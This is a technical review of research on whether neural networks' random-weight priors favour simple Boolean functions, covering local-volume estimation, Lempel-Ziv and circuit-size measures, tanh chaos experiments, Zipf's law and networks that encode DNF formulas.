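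Importance sampling reduces the problem by choosing long directions more often and correcting for the resulting bias. Scherlis and Belrose multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, which stretches some directions and shrinks others while leaving volumes unchanged. They measure the distance r along the new direction and average (r/|Pu|)^n instead of r^n. If the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid and P matches its shape, every sample gives the exact volume. For real networks, they build P from estimates of how sharply the loss curves along each weight. Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared gradients that can be used for these estimates, so building P takes almost no extra computation.

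Because the estimator is unbiased and never negative, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m. Overestimating by even 100 orders of magnitude is therefore practically impossible, while underestimating by thousands or millions of orders is normal. This makes it easy to compare choices of P, since the one that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate. The comparison doesn't show how far the best estimate is from the true volume, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know.

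They tested three networks:

- a 4,810-parameter network trained on handwritten digits;
- a version of the image network ConvNeXt with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR10;
- Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters.

The estimated local volume for Pythia is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. For ConvNeXt, the exponents are in the millions. Importance sampling raised the estimates for all three networks.

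The Pythia figure is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store a weight. Either the volume estimate is much too low, or training moved the weights to a region where the initialisation distribution has very little probability, or both. The figure also depends on the cutoff. Over most of the range tested, volume was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, so allowing ten times as much divergence would raise Pythia's volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude.

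Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained a "poisoned" ConvNeXt network with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a set of images outside the normal training data. The network still fitted the normal training data but generalised worse. By the end of training it had a smaller local volume than the ordinary network, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Its volume had been larger for much of training and fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps. At about the same point, the loss on ordinary validation images diverged strongly from the loss on the poison images. The difference in volume appeared even when they measured it using only normal training images, on which the two networks perform alike.

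Both figures are lower bounds, so the poisoned network might have a smaller estimate only because the shape of its neighbourhood makes the volume harder to estimate. Its estimate was smaller both with and without importance sampling, which is some reassurance, but without importance sampling a single outlying direction accounted for nearly all of the ordinary network's estimate.

Local volume also differs from P(f) because it leaves out every distant setting of the weights that computes the same function, including those that only reorder the hidden neurons. Scherlis and Belrose treat the negative logarithm of local volume as a measure of a network's complexity. This is reasonable for their purposes, but that measure can't be used to test the minimal-circuit claim, because the test needs a measure of complexity that doesn't come from the weights.

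### Scoring the functions

Most experiments on Boolean functions use a score based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the idea behind the zip format. One writes the truth table as a string, with the inputs in numerical order, and cuts it from left to right into pieces, each the shortest that hasn't occurred earlier in the string. A repetitive string gives few pieces. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the pieces forwards and backwards, take the average, and multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. (Constant strings simply score that logarithm.)

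Three-bit parity has the truth table 01101001, which splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and a leftover 1. Read backwards, the string also splits into five pieces. Its length is 8 and log₂ 8 = 3, so the score is 5 × 3 = 15.

*Entropy* is a cruder score that depends only on q, the fraction of 1s in the truth table. It equals −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a constant function. The table below compares both scores with exact circuit size, where any two-input gate is allowed, for four functions of three bits.

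| Function | Truth table | Entropy | Lempel-Ziv score | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 00001111 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| AND of all three | 00000001 | 0.54 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Majority | 00010111 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

Each of the three scores ranks the functions differently. AND is the simplest by entropy and by Lempel-Ziv, but the first input alone is simpler by circuit size because it needs no gates. Parity is more complex than majority by Lempel-Ziv but half as complex by circuit size, since it needs two gates and majority needs four. (One four-gate circuit for the majority of a, b and c is a XOR ((a XOR b) AND (a XOR c)).) If random networks computed majority more often than parity, that would be a bias towards simplicity by Lempel-Ziv but against it by circuit size.

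Some of this disagreement arises because the strings are very short. Mingard found that the Lempel-Ziv score of a random function grows roughly in proportion to the length of the truth table, while the score of parity grows more slowly, so parity does score as regular when there are more inputs. Other disagreements persist. A table that repeats 1001 takes one gate however many inputs there are, because the output depends only on the last two. A table that repeats 01001 compresses about as well, but its output depends on the row number modulo 5, and in the thesis its shortest DNF formula was not of constant size. A repeating table is easier to compress whatever its period, but the repetition lets a circuit ignore inputs only if the period is a power of two.

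The Lempel-Ziv score also depends on the order of the inputs. In the three-bit case, "first AND second" scores 9 and "second AND third" scores 10.5, although they are the same function with the inputs renamed. Valle Pérez and colleagues say the effect is negligible for seven bits as long as the ordering is simple.

Low entropy guarantees a small circuit, but functions with high entropy can have small or large circuits. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that a function of n bits with t ones in its table has a formula with at most nt − 1 AND and OR operations, not counting negations. (If there are fewer zeros than ones, t can be the number of zeros.) A seven-bit function with three ones needs at most 20. About 2.4 × 10^37 seven-bit functions have exactly 64 ones, which gives them an entropy of 1. They include functions that copy a single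 input, parity, and a vast number of functions whose tables have no pattern. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on targets from this group and found that error on the full table still tended to rise with the Lempel-Ziv score, so entropy doesn't capture everything that matters for learning.

They also found that their scores correlated with one another. But they checked this on functions that random networks had produced, so it provides little evidence about functions too rare to appear in the sample.

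### Why nobody uses exact circuit size

*A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) argues that circuit size has theoretical advantages over Kolmogorov complexity as a basis for learning Boolean functions. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, and a short program may run for a very long time. A circuit is simple to convert from one set of gates to another, and evaluating it takes time proportional to its number of gates.

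Finding the smallest circuit is the hard part. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide whether a given truth table has a circuit of at most s gates. According to *AC0[p] Lower Bounds against MCSP via the Coin Problem*, the only known algorithm, apart from trivial variations, is to try every circuit of up to that size. For a typical seven-bit function, the search would first have to go through all of the roughly 2^120 circuits of up to twelve gates, which is infeasible.

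Circuit size and frequency are both easier to measure for functions with few inputs. Donald Knuth worked out the exact circuit size of every function of up to five inputs for *The Art of Computer Programming*, and none needs more than twelve gates. With four inputs, 10^8 random draws give an average of about 1,500 appearances per function, although the distribution is so uneven that many functions will still appear rarely or never. With five inputs there are 4.3 billion functions, and 10^12 draws would give an average of about 230 appearances each.

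Researchers could compare P(f) directly with exact circuit size for functions of four inputs, and probably five, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for neural networks. The nearest equivalent is a three-input calculation by Chauvin and colleagues for random formulas. For seven inputs, the best available option is to compare functions whose exact circuit size has a short proof, such as parity and the AND of all seven bits.

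## Which functions random networks favour

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random versions of the seven-bit network compute functions with low Lempel-Ziv scores far more often than functions with high scores. Later work has shown that part of this effect is a bias towards truth tables that are nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s, and that some architectures don't favour simple functions at all.

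### An upper bound on probability

In a sample of 10^8 random networks, every function that appeared often had a low score. The highest probability at each score fell roughly exponentially as the score rose, in line with the formula

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the score and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for each function, and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input.

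The formula comes from a coding argument that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had made for input-output maps in general. Anyone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution can, in principle, calculate the probability P(f) of every function f and give each function a binary code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A description of the network followed by the code word then fully describes f, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, where c is the length of the network's description. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)), where K now stands for Kolmogorov complexity.

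This shows that highly probable functions must be simple, but simple functions can be rare. Parity, for example, has a short program even if random networks rarely compute it. Sampling tends to miss such functions because most sampled functions have a probability close to the upper bound.

The argument doesn't show that a network has any bias either, since the inequality also holds if all functions are equally likely. For seven-bit functions, the bound rules out nothing because c is too large. A program that evaluates a network on 128 inputs is well over 128 bits long in any ordinary programming language, so c exceeds the complexity of almost any seven-bit function, and the upper bound on that function's probability is greater than 1. The steep fall that Valle Pérez and colleagues saw is therefore an experimental finding, and *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions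 with low entropy* says that theory doesn't yet fully explain why the formula works so well for small systems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites this line of work only as "some indications" of a simplicity bias in the sense of universal computation.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs. They recorded how 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network (a type designed for images) labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR10. The more probable labellings had fewer decision boundaries near the images. In a separate test on 10,000 images, they replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, and the estimated prior probability of the labels fell by many orders of magnitude. This suggests that the prior favours the labels people care about, which bears on the second half of the minimal-circuit claim. Both results rely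 on expectation propagation, so the direction of the trends is more certain than their size.

### Lopsided truth tables

The simplest network to analyse is a *perceptron*, which has no hidden layers. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that if a weight of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of 1s in the truth table of a perceptron with n inputs is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^n − 1. Each number has probability 2^−n, so with seven inputs the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if all Boolean functions were equally likely.

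To prove this, suppose the sizes of the seven weights are fixed, and let N be the set of inputs whose weights are negative. On each row of the table, the weighted sum is the total size of the positive weights that are switched on minus the total size of the negative weights that are switched on. Adding the total size of the weights in N to this sum shows that it is positive exactly when the positive weights that are on and the negative weights that are off together outweigh N. Across the 128 rows, the inputs with these weights form every possible set exactly once, so the number of 1s in the table is the number of sets that outweigh N. N is equally likely to be any of the 128 sets, so it is equally likely to have any rank when they are ordered by weight. Every count from 0 to 127 is therefore equally likely.

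By contrast, nearly all uniformly random truth tables have close to 64 ones. The probability that one has at most six 1s or at most six 0s is 3 × 10^−29, compared with 13/128, or about one in ten, for a random perceptron. Such tables need at most 41 AND and OR operations, not counting negations, so random perceptrons are biased towards small formulas.

However, the bias doesn't follow circuit size closely. If the weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, one can work out some of the probabilities exactly:

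| Function of seven bits | Number of 1s | Two-input gates needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | at most 1 | 1/128 |
| First input AND none of the others | 1 | 6 | 1/896 |
| Copy the first input | 64 | 0 | 1/645,120 |
| Parity | 64 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third functions both require a positive first weight and six negative weights. For the second, the first weight must also be the smallest of the seven in magnitude, which has probability 1/7. For the third, it must be larger in magnitude than the other six combined, which has probability 1/5,040. So the perceptron computes the second function, which needs six gates, 720 times as often as the third, which needs none. Parity has probability zero because no perceptron can compute it.

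The sampling results are hard to interpret mainly because a lopsided truth table, whose outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s, is also compressible, needs only a small circuit, and rarely changes its output when one input bit flips. Probability will therefore rise with simplicity on any of these measures, even if random networks favour only lopsidedness.

Random networks still favour some truth tables over others with the same number of 1s. Among perceptron functions with exactly 64 ones, the seven most common each copy a single input. These functions have the smallest possible circuits, but they are also the balanced functions least sensitive to flipping an input bit, so the result fits both a bias towards small circuits and a bias towards low sensitivity. The bias at a fixed number of 1s is weaker when weights are drawn from a uniform distribution than from a normal one, but every number of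 1s is equally probable regardless of the shape of the weight distribution.

Hidden layers make lopsided truth tables even more common. The paper proves that adding a layer to a very wide ReLU network never raises the average entropy of the truth table, provided the network has no offsets or sufficiently large ones. In the limit of many layers, the two constant functions take almost all of the probability, split equally between them. Large random offsets have the same effect in a perceptron, because the offset then outweighs the inputs and determines the output.

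The perceptron's preference for lopsided tables disappears in one case, when the input bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Flipping every bit then reverses the sign of the weighted sum, so each input that gives 1 is paired with an input that gives 0, and every table has exactly 64 ones. Relabelling the bits does not change the circuits. The preference returns with a few ReLU layers or large enough offsets.

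### Weakening the bias on purpose

Random networks' preference for simple functions may not explain why trained networks generalise. A test of whether it does would ideally change the prior and nothing else, but this is difficult with ReLU networks, because making their random weights larger barely changes P(f). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) comes closest so far to a controlled test of the prior's effect. It avoids the problem with ReLU by using units that apply the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

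The networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The experimenters varied σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights, from 1 to 8. When σ_w is small, a deep tanh network is in the *ordered regime*, where the signals from two different inputs become more alike with each layer. When σ_w is large, it is in the *chaotic regime*, where small differences grow and even similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs.

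In the preprint of the same paper, Mingard and colleagues analyse the limit in which the width, the depth and σ_w all go to infinity. The outputs on different inputs become independent, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Every labelling of m inputs therefore has probability 2^−m, so the networks no longer favour some labellings over others.

At σ_w = 1, the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias towards simple functions was weaker, but the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

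The experimenters then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that picks recently misclassified examples more often, and started from 1,000 random initialisations. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made considerably more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The gap shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds did poorly on the most complex ones. An unbiased learner, which picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training rows, did no better than chance.

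Even a factor of 10^25 may not be enough bias to make a random network likely to compute a simple function, because complex functions are far more numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, these effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. The prior at σ_w = 1 was nearly flat in this sense. If probability instead fell as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of all functions at a given complexity would quadruple with every 10 additional bits and grow a millionfold with 100. A random network would then almost always compute something complex, even though each simple function would still be much more likely than each complex one.

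The functions that training found fit this account. Networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, and those with σ_w = 8 learned more complex ones. In another test, with 100 training rows, the experimenters discarded every solution whose Lempel-Ziv score exceeded a cutoff. Raising the cutoff steadily increased the error of the learner with no bias. Once the cutoff was above the target's score, raising it further had little effect on the networks with σ_w = 1, because they seldom learned functions more complex than the target. In 10,000 samples, these networks produced no solutions with scores above about 70, while the networks with σ_w = 8 produced none below about 70.

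σ_w also sets the point from which training starts, so chaotic networks might generalise badly because gradient descent works badly in them, whatever their prior. To test this, the experimenters predicted the complexity of the learned functions from the prior alone. For each level of complexity, they took the five most accurate functions, averaged their chances of fitting the training data, and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. A function with error ε fits m training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The predictions captured the main features of what training found, for three targets and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 rows. Using only the best function at each level, or the best 50, changed little. So for these small networks, the prior seems to account for most of the difference in generalisation.

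The evidence from photographs is weaker. The paper trained fully connected networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR10. Test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. Judging by the scales of the published plots, the errors ranged roughly from 10 to 70 percent for MNIST but only from 56 to 68 percent for CIFAR10, where guessing gives 90 percent. The CIFAR10 networks therefore performed poorly at every setting, and the prior made a modest difference to their error.

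For images, the paper measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, roughly the share of images that have a differently classified point close by. Random ten-layer networks with σ_w = 2 had high ratios much more often than those with σ_w = 1. When the experimenters corrupted 25 or 50 percent of the MNIST training labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets. They could not calculate predictions from the prior for systems of this size, so the evidence for images is that the results resemble the seven-bit ones.

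Varying σ_w is an imprecise test of the minimal-circuit claim. Chaos makes the output sensitive to small changes in the input. It also makes the outputs nearly independent, which pushes the fraction of 1s towards half. Raising σ_w therefore weakens the preferences for insensitive, lopsided and compressible functions together, so the experiment cannot show which of them matters for generalisation.

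Parity is a useful test because it has a small circuit but none of the other advantages, apart from some compressibility. Mingard and colleagues found that networks trained on part of parity's truth table can do worse than chance on the rest. A likely reason is that neighbouring inputs always have opposite parity, so a network that tends to give neighbours the same label will be systematically wrong. Averaged over all 2^128 targets, every learning algorithm gets exactly half of the unseen rows wrong, so a network that beats chance on simple tables must do worse than chance on some others.

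### Architectures that prefer complex functions

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that each architecture, including tanh networks, is biased towards functions of a particular complexity, which need not be low. They gave random networks two real-valued inputs and plotted the output as a greyscale image. They measured how rapidly the image varied, using waves and polynomials, and how well it compressed. The measures agreed closely.

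Almost all the random ReLU networks produced smooth, simple images, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, the images became much more complex as the weights or the depth increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every architecture towards simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together raised complexity, while width had no effect.

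Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference among frequencies, by fixing its input weights so that each hidden unit contributes one wave. Its random functions look like white noise. It can be trained by gradient descent, but it is useless in practice because it doesn't generalise. Chiang and colleagues had earlier shown that networks found by "guess and check", which draws random weights and keeps those that fit the training data, can generalise about as well as trained ones. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this result with a different loss function but not with the unbiased architecture. This is good evidence that the success of guess and check depends on the parameter-function map.

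They also showed that a preference for simplicity can be harmful. In one task, the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by M. The label changes more rapidly as M gets smaller. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions, provided the experimenters scaled up the signals inside the network by the right amount. That amount was larger for smaller M.

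The task bears on the minimal-circuit claim because the version with the smallest circuit is not the one that varies most slowly. If the numbers are written in binary, M = 4 needs the smallest circuit, since only the last two bits of each number affect the remainder. All four bits matter when dividing by 10 or 7. The ReLU networks failed on M = 4 but succeeded on a version that needs a larger circuit. This isn't a direct test, because the networks received each number as a single quantity and would have had to extract the bits themselves. But the result fits the view that ReLU networks are biased towards functions that vary slowly, and that these often, though not always, have small circuits.

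In a second task, each handwritten digit appeared with a coloured band, and during training both the digit and the colour predicted the answer. Networks biased towards very simple functions relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest for networks biased towards functions of intermediate complexity, and fell for those biased towards more complex functions.

Teney and colleagues tested whether the starting point matters more than the architecture, a possible concern in both these experiments and the σ_w experiment. They took an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that compute a complex one. Training did not lead to complex solutions, so starting from a complex function is not enough to produce them.

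The pattern also appears in untrained language models. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate 100 tokens (pieces of text) from a random first token. Averaged over 1,000 sequences, the output was fairly compressible. It became more compressible when they switched the model to ReLU units, and less so with tanh or sine units. This experiment measured the complexity of the text a random model produces, which is quite different from the circuit size of the function it computes.

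### Zipf's law

The probabilities of about 1/(88.7r) in the seven-bit network follow Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words in a text. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found the same law in almost every system he sampled, including fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, a transformer (the architecture behind language models) and a network for graph data. These results come from a joint paper that was unpublished in October 2025 and still seems to be.

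He drew 10^8 settings of the weights for each system and recorded how they labelled either 20 or 100 inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million possible labellings, so the sample shows the whole curve, which follows the law except at the first few ranks and the very last. With 100 inputs there are about 10^30 labellings and the sample misses nearly all of them, but the height of the measured part of the curve is still evidence about the rest. If the law holds for all 2^100 labellings, the r-th must have a probability of about 1/(69r) for the probabilities to sum to one, and the measured curves agree with this kind of calculation. If probability fell slightly faster, as 1/r^1.1, the constant would have to be about seven times as large.

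Mingard also argues that a prior flatter than this cannot generalise perfectly. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 1/rank^α, and make the most favourable assumption about the order, which is that functions closer to the target rank higher. Train on a fraction q of the m inputs and sample from the posterior. Only one function is right on every unseen input, but a great many are wrong on a fraction ε of them. Their number grows exponentially with m at the rate (1 − q)H(ε), where H is the entropy of a table with a fraction ε of 1s. Their lower rank reduces the probability of each at the rate αH((1 − q)ε). The posterior concentrates on the ε for which the first rate exceeds the second by the most. For α below 1, this is where

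log(1/ε − 1) = α · log(1/((1 − q)ε) − 1).

If half of the inputs are used for training, the error is 50 percent for α = 0, 29 percent for α = 0.5, 5 percent for α = 0.8, 0.2 percent for α = 0.9 and zero for α = 1. So a slightly too flat prior may do little damage, at least under this very favourable ordering. Real priors are not centred on the target and can do worse. When Mingard trained ten-layer tanh networks on MNIST images sorted into two classes, raising σ_w lowered α and increased the test error, which stayed above the theoretical minimum.

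With a prior steeper than Zipf's law, a learner that allows for some wrong labels in the training data underfits exponentially many targets, meaning it makes more training errors than the noise can explain. Mingard found no network whose random weights gave such a steep prior.

On this argument, Zipf's law is necessary for good learning but not sufficient, because it describes how quickly probability falls with rank and not which functions rank first. That order differs between architectures. Mingard gives an example of a useless prior that follows the law. In this example, the network's outputs on every pair of inputs have the same correlation. If that correlation is 1/2, the truth table has the same distribution as if someone picked a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and then set each of the 128 outputs to 1 with probability p. Every number of 1s from 0 to 128 then has probability 1/129,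 much as in the perceptron, and all tables with the same number of 1s are equally likely. The tables, sorted by probability, approximately follow Zipf's law, in steps. But parity is as likely as any patternless table with 64 ones, and after seeing half the rows, a learner with this prior can only predict whichever label has been more common so far.

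## Networks that correspond to logical formulas

An ordinary network has no gates to count, so the experiments described so far compared P(f) with substitutes for gate count, such as Lempel-Ziv scores. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a small network that avoids this problem because each setting of its weights corresponds to a logical formula that one can read off directly. For some functions, including seven-bit parity, one can also calculate P(f) exactly.

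### Reading the formula from the weights

The formulas are in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs. Each AND is a *term*, and each input or negated input in a term is a *literal*. A formula's length is its total number of literals. For example, the majority of three inputs a, b and c is (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c), which has three terms and length six.

The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit computes one term. The weight from an input to the unit is 1 if the input appears in the term, −1 if its negation appears, and 0 if neither does. The unit's offset is 1 minus the number of its weights that equal 1. Before the ReLU, the unit's value is then 1 minus the number of literals that are false, so after the ReLU it is 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if at least one hidden unit is on, so it computes the OR of the terms.

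This is the network for majority:

| Hidden unit | Weight from a | Weight from b | Weight from c | Offset | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | a AND b |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | a AND c |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | b AND c |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ignored | none |

If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the first three units give 1, 0 and 0, so the output is 1. If only a is 1, all three give 0 (the third has a value of −1 before the ReLU), so the output is 0. A unit whose weights are all zero has no effect on the output.

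The translation works in both directions, so weight settings and formulas match one to one, apart from the order of the hidden units. But a function has many formulas. Majority, for instance, also has a formula with one term for each of the four rows of its truth table where the output is 1. That formula has length 12 and corresponds to a different weight setting.

One more adjustable sign can negate the whole output, so the hidden units need to list only the inputs that give 1 or only those that give 0, whichever are fewer. The smaller group contains at most half of the 2^n possible n-bit inputs, so 2^(n−1) hidden units are enough. For seven bits, that is 64 units.

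Every non-zero weight in the first layer is 1 or −1, so the sum of their squares is simply the number of literals. The smallest sum with which the network can compute f is therefore the length of the shortest DNF for f:

K_DNF(f) = minimum of Σ w², over all first-layer weights that compute f.

The minimum for majority is six. This minimum is a useful measure of complexity because one can define it without mentioning networks, and it is also a minimum weight norm. Training with *weight decay* (a penalty on large weights) pushes the weight norm down.

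### Why long formulas are rare

Mingard and colleagues sample from the prior by drawing each first-layer weight from −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and negating the output with probability 1/2. With seven inputs, each of the 64 hidden units receives one of 3^7 = 2,187 possible terms at random.

Suppose the coin leaves the output as it is. The network computes f if no hidden unit is on where f is 0, and at least one is on wherever f is 1. Call a term *safe* if it is never true where f is 0. If a fraction h of the terms are safe, all 64 units get safe terms with probability h^64, so this is the most that the probability of f can be. (If the coin negates the output, the same reasoning applies with 0 and 1 swapped.)

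When a function's 1s fill large blocks of the truth table, a few short terms cover them. Many terms then avoid the 0s, because adding literals to a term that covers no 0s never makes it cover one. When the 1s are scattered among 0s, only long terms avoid the 0s, and few of them do. The function also needs many terms, all of which must appear in the hidden layer. Functions with long DNFs therefore tend to be exponentially rare.

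Counting safe terms gives these figures for the 64-unit network:

| Function of seven bits | Two-input gates needed | DNF length | Safe terms | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all seven inputs | 6 | 7 | 94% | between 10^−13 and 0.011 |
| Copy the first input | 0 | 1 | 33% | 3 × 10^−31 |
| XOR of the first two inputs | 1 | 4 | 22% | below 2 × 10^−42 |
| Parity of the first four inputs | 3 | 32 | 10% | below 10^−64 |
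| Parity of all seven inputs | 6 | 448 | 3% | 2 × 10^−125 |

Under a uniform distribution, each function would have probability 3 × 10^−39.

From the second row down, probability falls as DNF length rises. The AND of all seven inputs is an exception, since it is at least 10^17 times as likely as copying one input but has a longer DNF. It is more likely because the network can negate its output, so the hidden layer only has to compute a function that is 0 on a single row, and nearly every term is 0 on that row. Random perceptrons have the same bias toward lopsided truth tables.

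DNF length therefore doesn't determine P(f). Mingard and colleagues also expected functions of similar DNF length to differ widely in probability, because they found from bounds for large n that the logarithm of P(f) scales differently with DNF length for functions with only a few 1s than for parities. Their summary that the prior "exponentially favors" short DNFs describes a trend with large exceptions.

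The trend appears in samples. With four inputs and 10^8 draws, the logarithm of the estimated probability fell roughly linearly as DNF length rose. Functions of the same length differed in probability, but by much less than the full range across all lengths. The Lempel-Ziv score predicted probability much less well than DNF length did. With seven inputs, the probabilities span too wide a range for sampling to test the trend properly. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) also derives an exponential bias towards simple functions for logic operations applied repeatedly in a fully connected architecture.

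Width strongly affects this prior, though it makes little difference to that of ordinary networks. An extra term can only turn on more of the hidden layer's outputs, so a very wide network nearly always computes a constant function. Mingard proves that doubling the width from 64 to 128 hidden units is enough to give the two constant functions together at least 94 percent of the total probability. He also found that, for four and five inputs, the prior followed Zipf's law at the minimum width of 2^(n−1) but departed from it at twice that width.

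### Training the network

Mingard and colleagues trained networks with seven inputs and 128 hidden units on three families of targets:

- parities of between one and seven of the inputs;
- truth tables with a chosen number of 1s in random places;
- truth tables that repeat a short random pattern.

The experiments used training sets of 16, 32, 64 and 96 rows, tested on the remaining rows, and averaged the results over ten random choices of training set.

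Standard gradient descent cannot train weights that are limited to −1, 0 and 1. The main experiments instead used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which changes one weight at a time. It proposes a random change and accepts it with probability

min(1, e^(−κΔL − λΔN)),

where ΔL is the change in training error, ΔN is the change in the number of non-zero weights, and κ is 1,000. Such a large κ makes the algorithm reject almost any change that increases the error. With λ = 0 and enough steps, it samples approximately from the posterior. A positive λ adds weight decay.

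The training algorithm could also set a hidden unit's output weight to zero. The sampling procedure for the prior did not allow this for units with any non-zero input weight. The difference matters at 128 units, because a zero output weight removes an unwanted term.

Without weight decay, the networks learned targets with short DNFs and failed on those with long ones. They eventually learned parities of up to four inputs, whose shortest DNFs have at most 32 literals. On parities of six and seven inputs, whose shortest DNFs have 192 and 448 literals, they never did better than chance, however many training rows they had.

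Weight decay helped on the simple targets, especially with small training sets. With 64 training rows, adding it was enough for the network to learn to copy a single input perfectly. For a parity of four inputs, the weights trained with weight decay matched the shortest formula exactly, with eight terms and no extra literals. In the run shown without weight decay, the weights were also sparse, but test accuracy reached only 89 percent. Weight decay made little difference for parities of more than four inputs.

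To see how much of this was due to imperfect search, the experimenters compared the results with those of an exhaustive method that always returns the shortest DNF that fits the training rows. For parities of up to four inputs, the network with weight decay did nearly as well as the exhaustive method. The experimenters also tried a greedy algorithm that checks every change to a single weight and picks one of the best. Its learning curves looked much like those of Metropolis–Hastings, so the pattern doesn't depend on sampling from the posterior.

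Mingard and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay with the approximation

P_λ(f | D) ∝ e^(−λ K_DNF(f)) · P(f | D),

in which each additional literal in the shortest DNF reduces a function's posterior probability by a further factor of e^λ. The approximation assumes that, for each function, the weight settings with the fewest non-zero weights dominate. This requires a strong penalty. The network has 896 first-layer weights, and each zero weight in a switched-off unit could equally be 1 or −1, so the sparsest settings dominate only if λ is above about 7.

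The reported value of λ is 0.01. With that value, the acceptance rule as printed would accept 99 percent of changes that add one weight without affecting the error, compared with 100 percent without weight decay. That difference is too small to set most of a network's weights to zero, yet the number of non-zero weights fell sharply, so the penalty in the actual runs was probably stronger than the printed rule implies. The experiments still show that penalising weights favours short formulas in this network, but they don't confirm the size of the effect that the approximation predicts.

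### Parity as the test case

Parity has the longest shortest DNF of any seven-bit function, with one seven-literal term for each of its 64 ones. In the 64-unit network, each hidden unit must therefore compute a different one of these terms. There are 64! ways to arrange them, out of 3^448 settings of the first-layer weights, which gives

P(parity) = 64! / 3^448 ≈ 2 × 10^−125.

Random weights in this discrete network produce parity less often than the uniform distribution does, by a factor of about 10^86. The weight-counting bound for the ReLU network with two hidden layers did not settle the direction of the difference for that network.

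Parity and its complement are the least likely of all functions with exactly 64 ones. Any such function has a formula with one term for each of the 64 rows where it outputs one, and the network can arrange those terms in 64! ways. If two of those rows differ in only one input, a shorter term can cover both, which adds further weight settings. Parity and its complement are the only functions with 64 ones that have no such pair of rows.

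A prior that favoured small circuits would do roughly the opposite. Parity needs six two-input gates, while most functions with 64 ones need at least thirteen. The AND of all seven inputs also needs six gates, yet it is more than 10^111 times as likely as parity. This network's prior therefore favours short formulas of the network's own depth (ORs of ANDs) rather than small circuits in general.

Parity also has a short formula if more depth is allowed. Each of its six XORs is an OR of two ANDs with two literals each, so a deeper network of the same kind could compute parity with 24 literals in its AND units instead of 448. This does not show that random weights in such a network would favour parity, and Mingard and colleagues studied only networks with a single hidden layer.

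The preference for short DNFs also explains an odd result from the training experiments, which is that accuracy on seven-bit parity got worse as the training set grew. Take the extreme case of a learner that has seen 127 of the 128 rows and returns the shortest DNF that fits them:

- If the missing row should be 1, predicting 0 saves a whole term of seven literals.
- If the missing row should be 0, its seven neighbours are all 1s. Predicting 1 allows the learner to drop one literal from each neighbour's term, which also saves seven literals.

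The learner is wrong either way. A learner that returned the smallest circuit of two-input gates that fits the 127 rows would be right, because six gates are enough to compute parity and any other function that fits those rows needs more.

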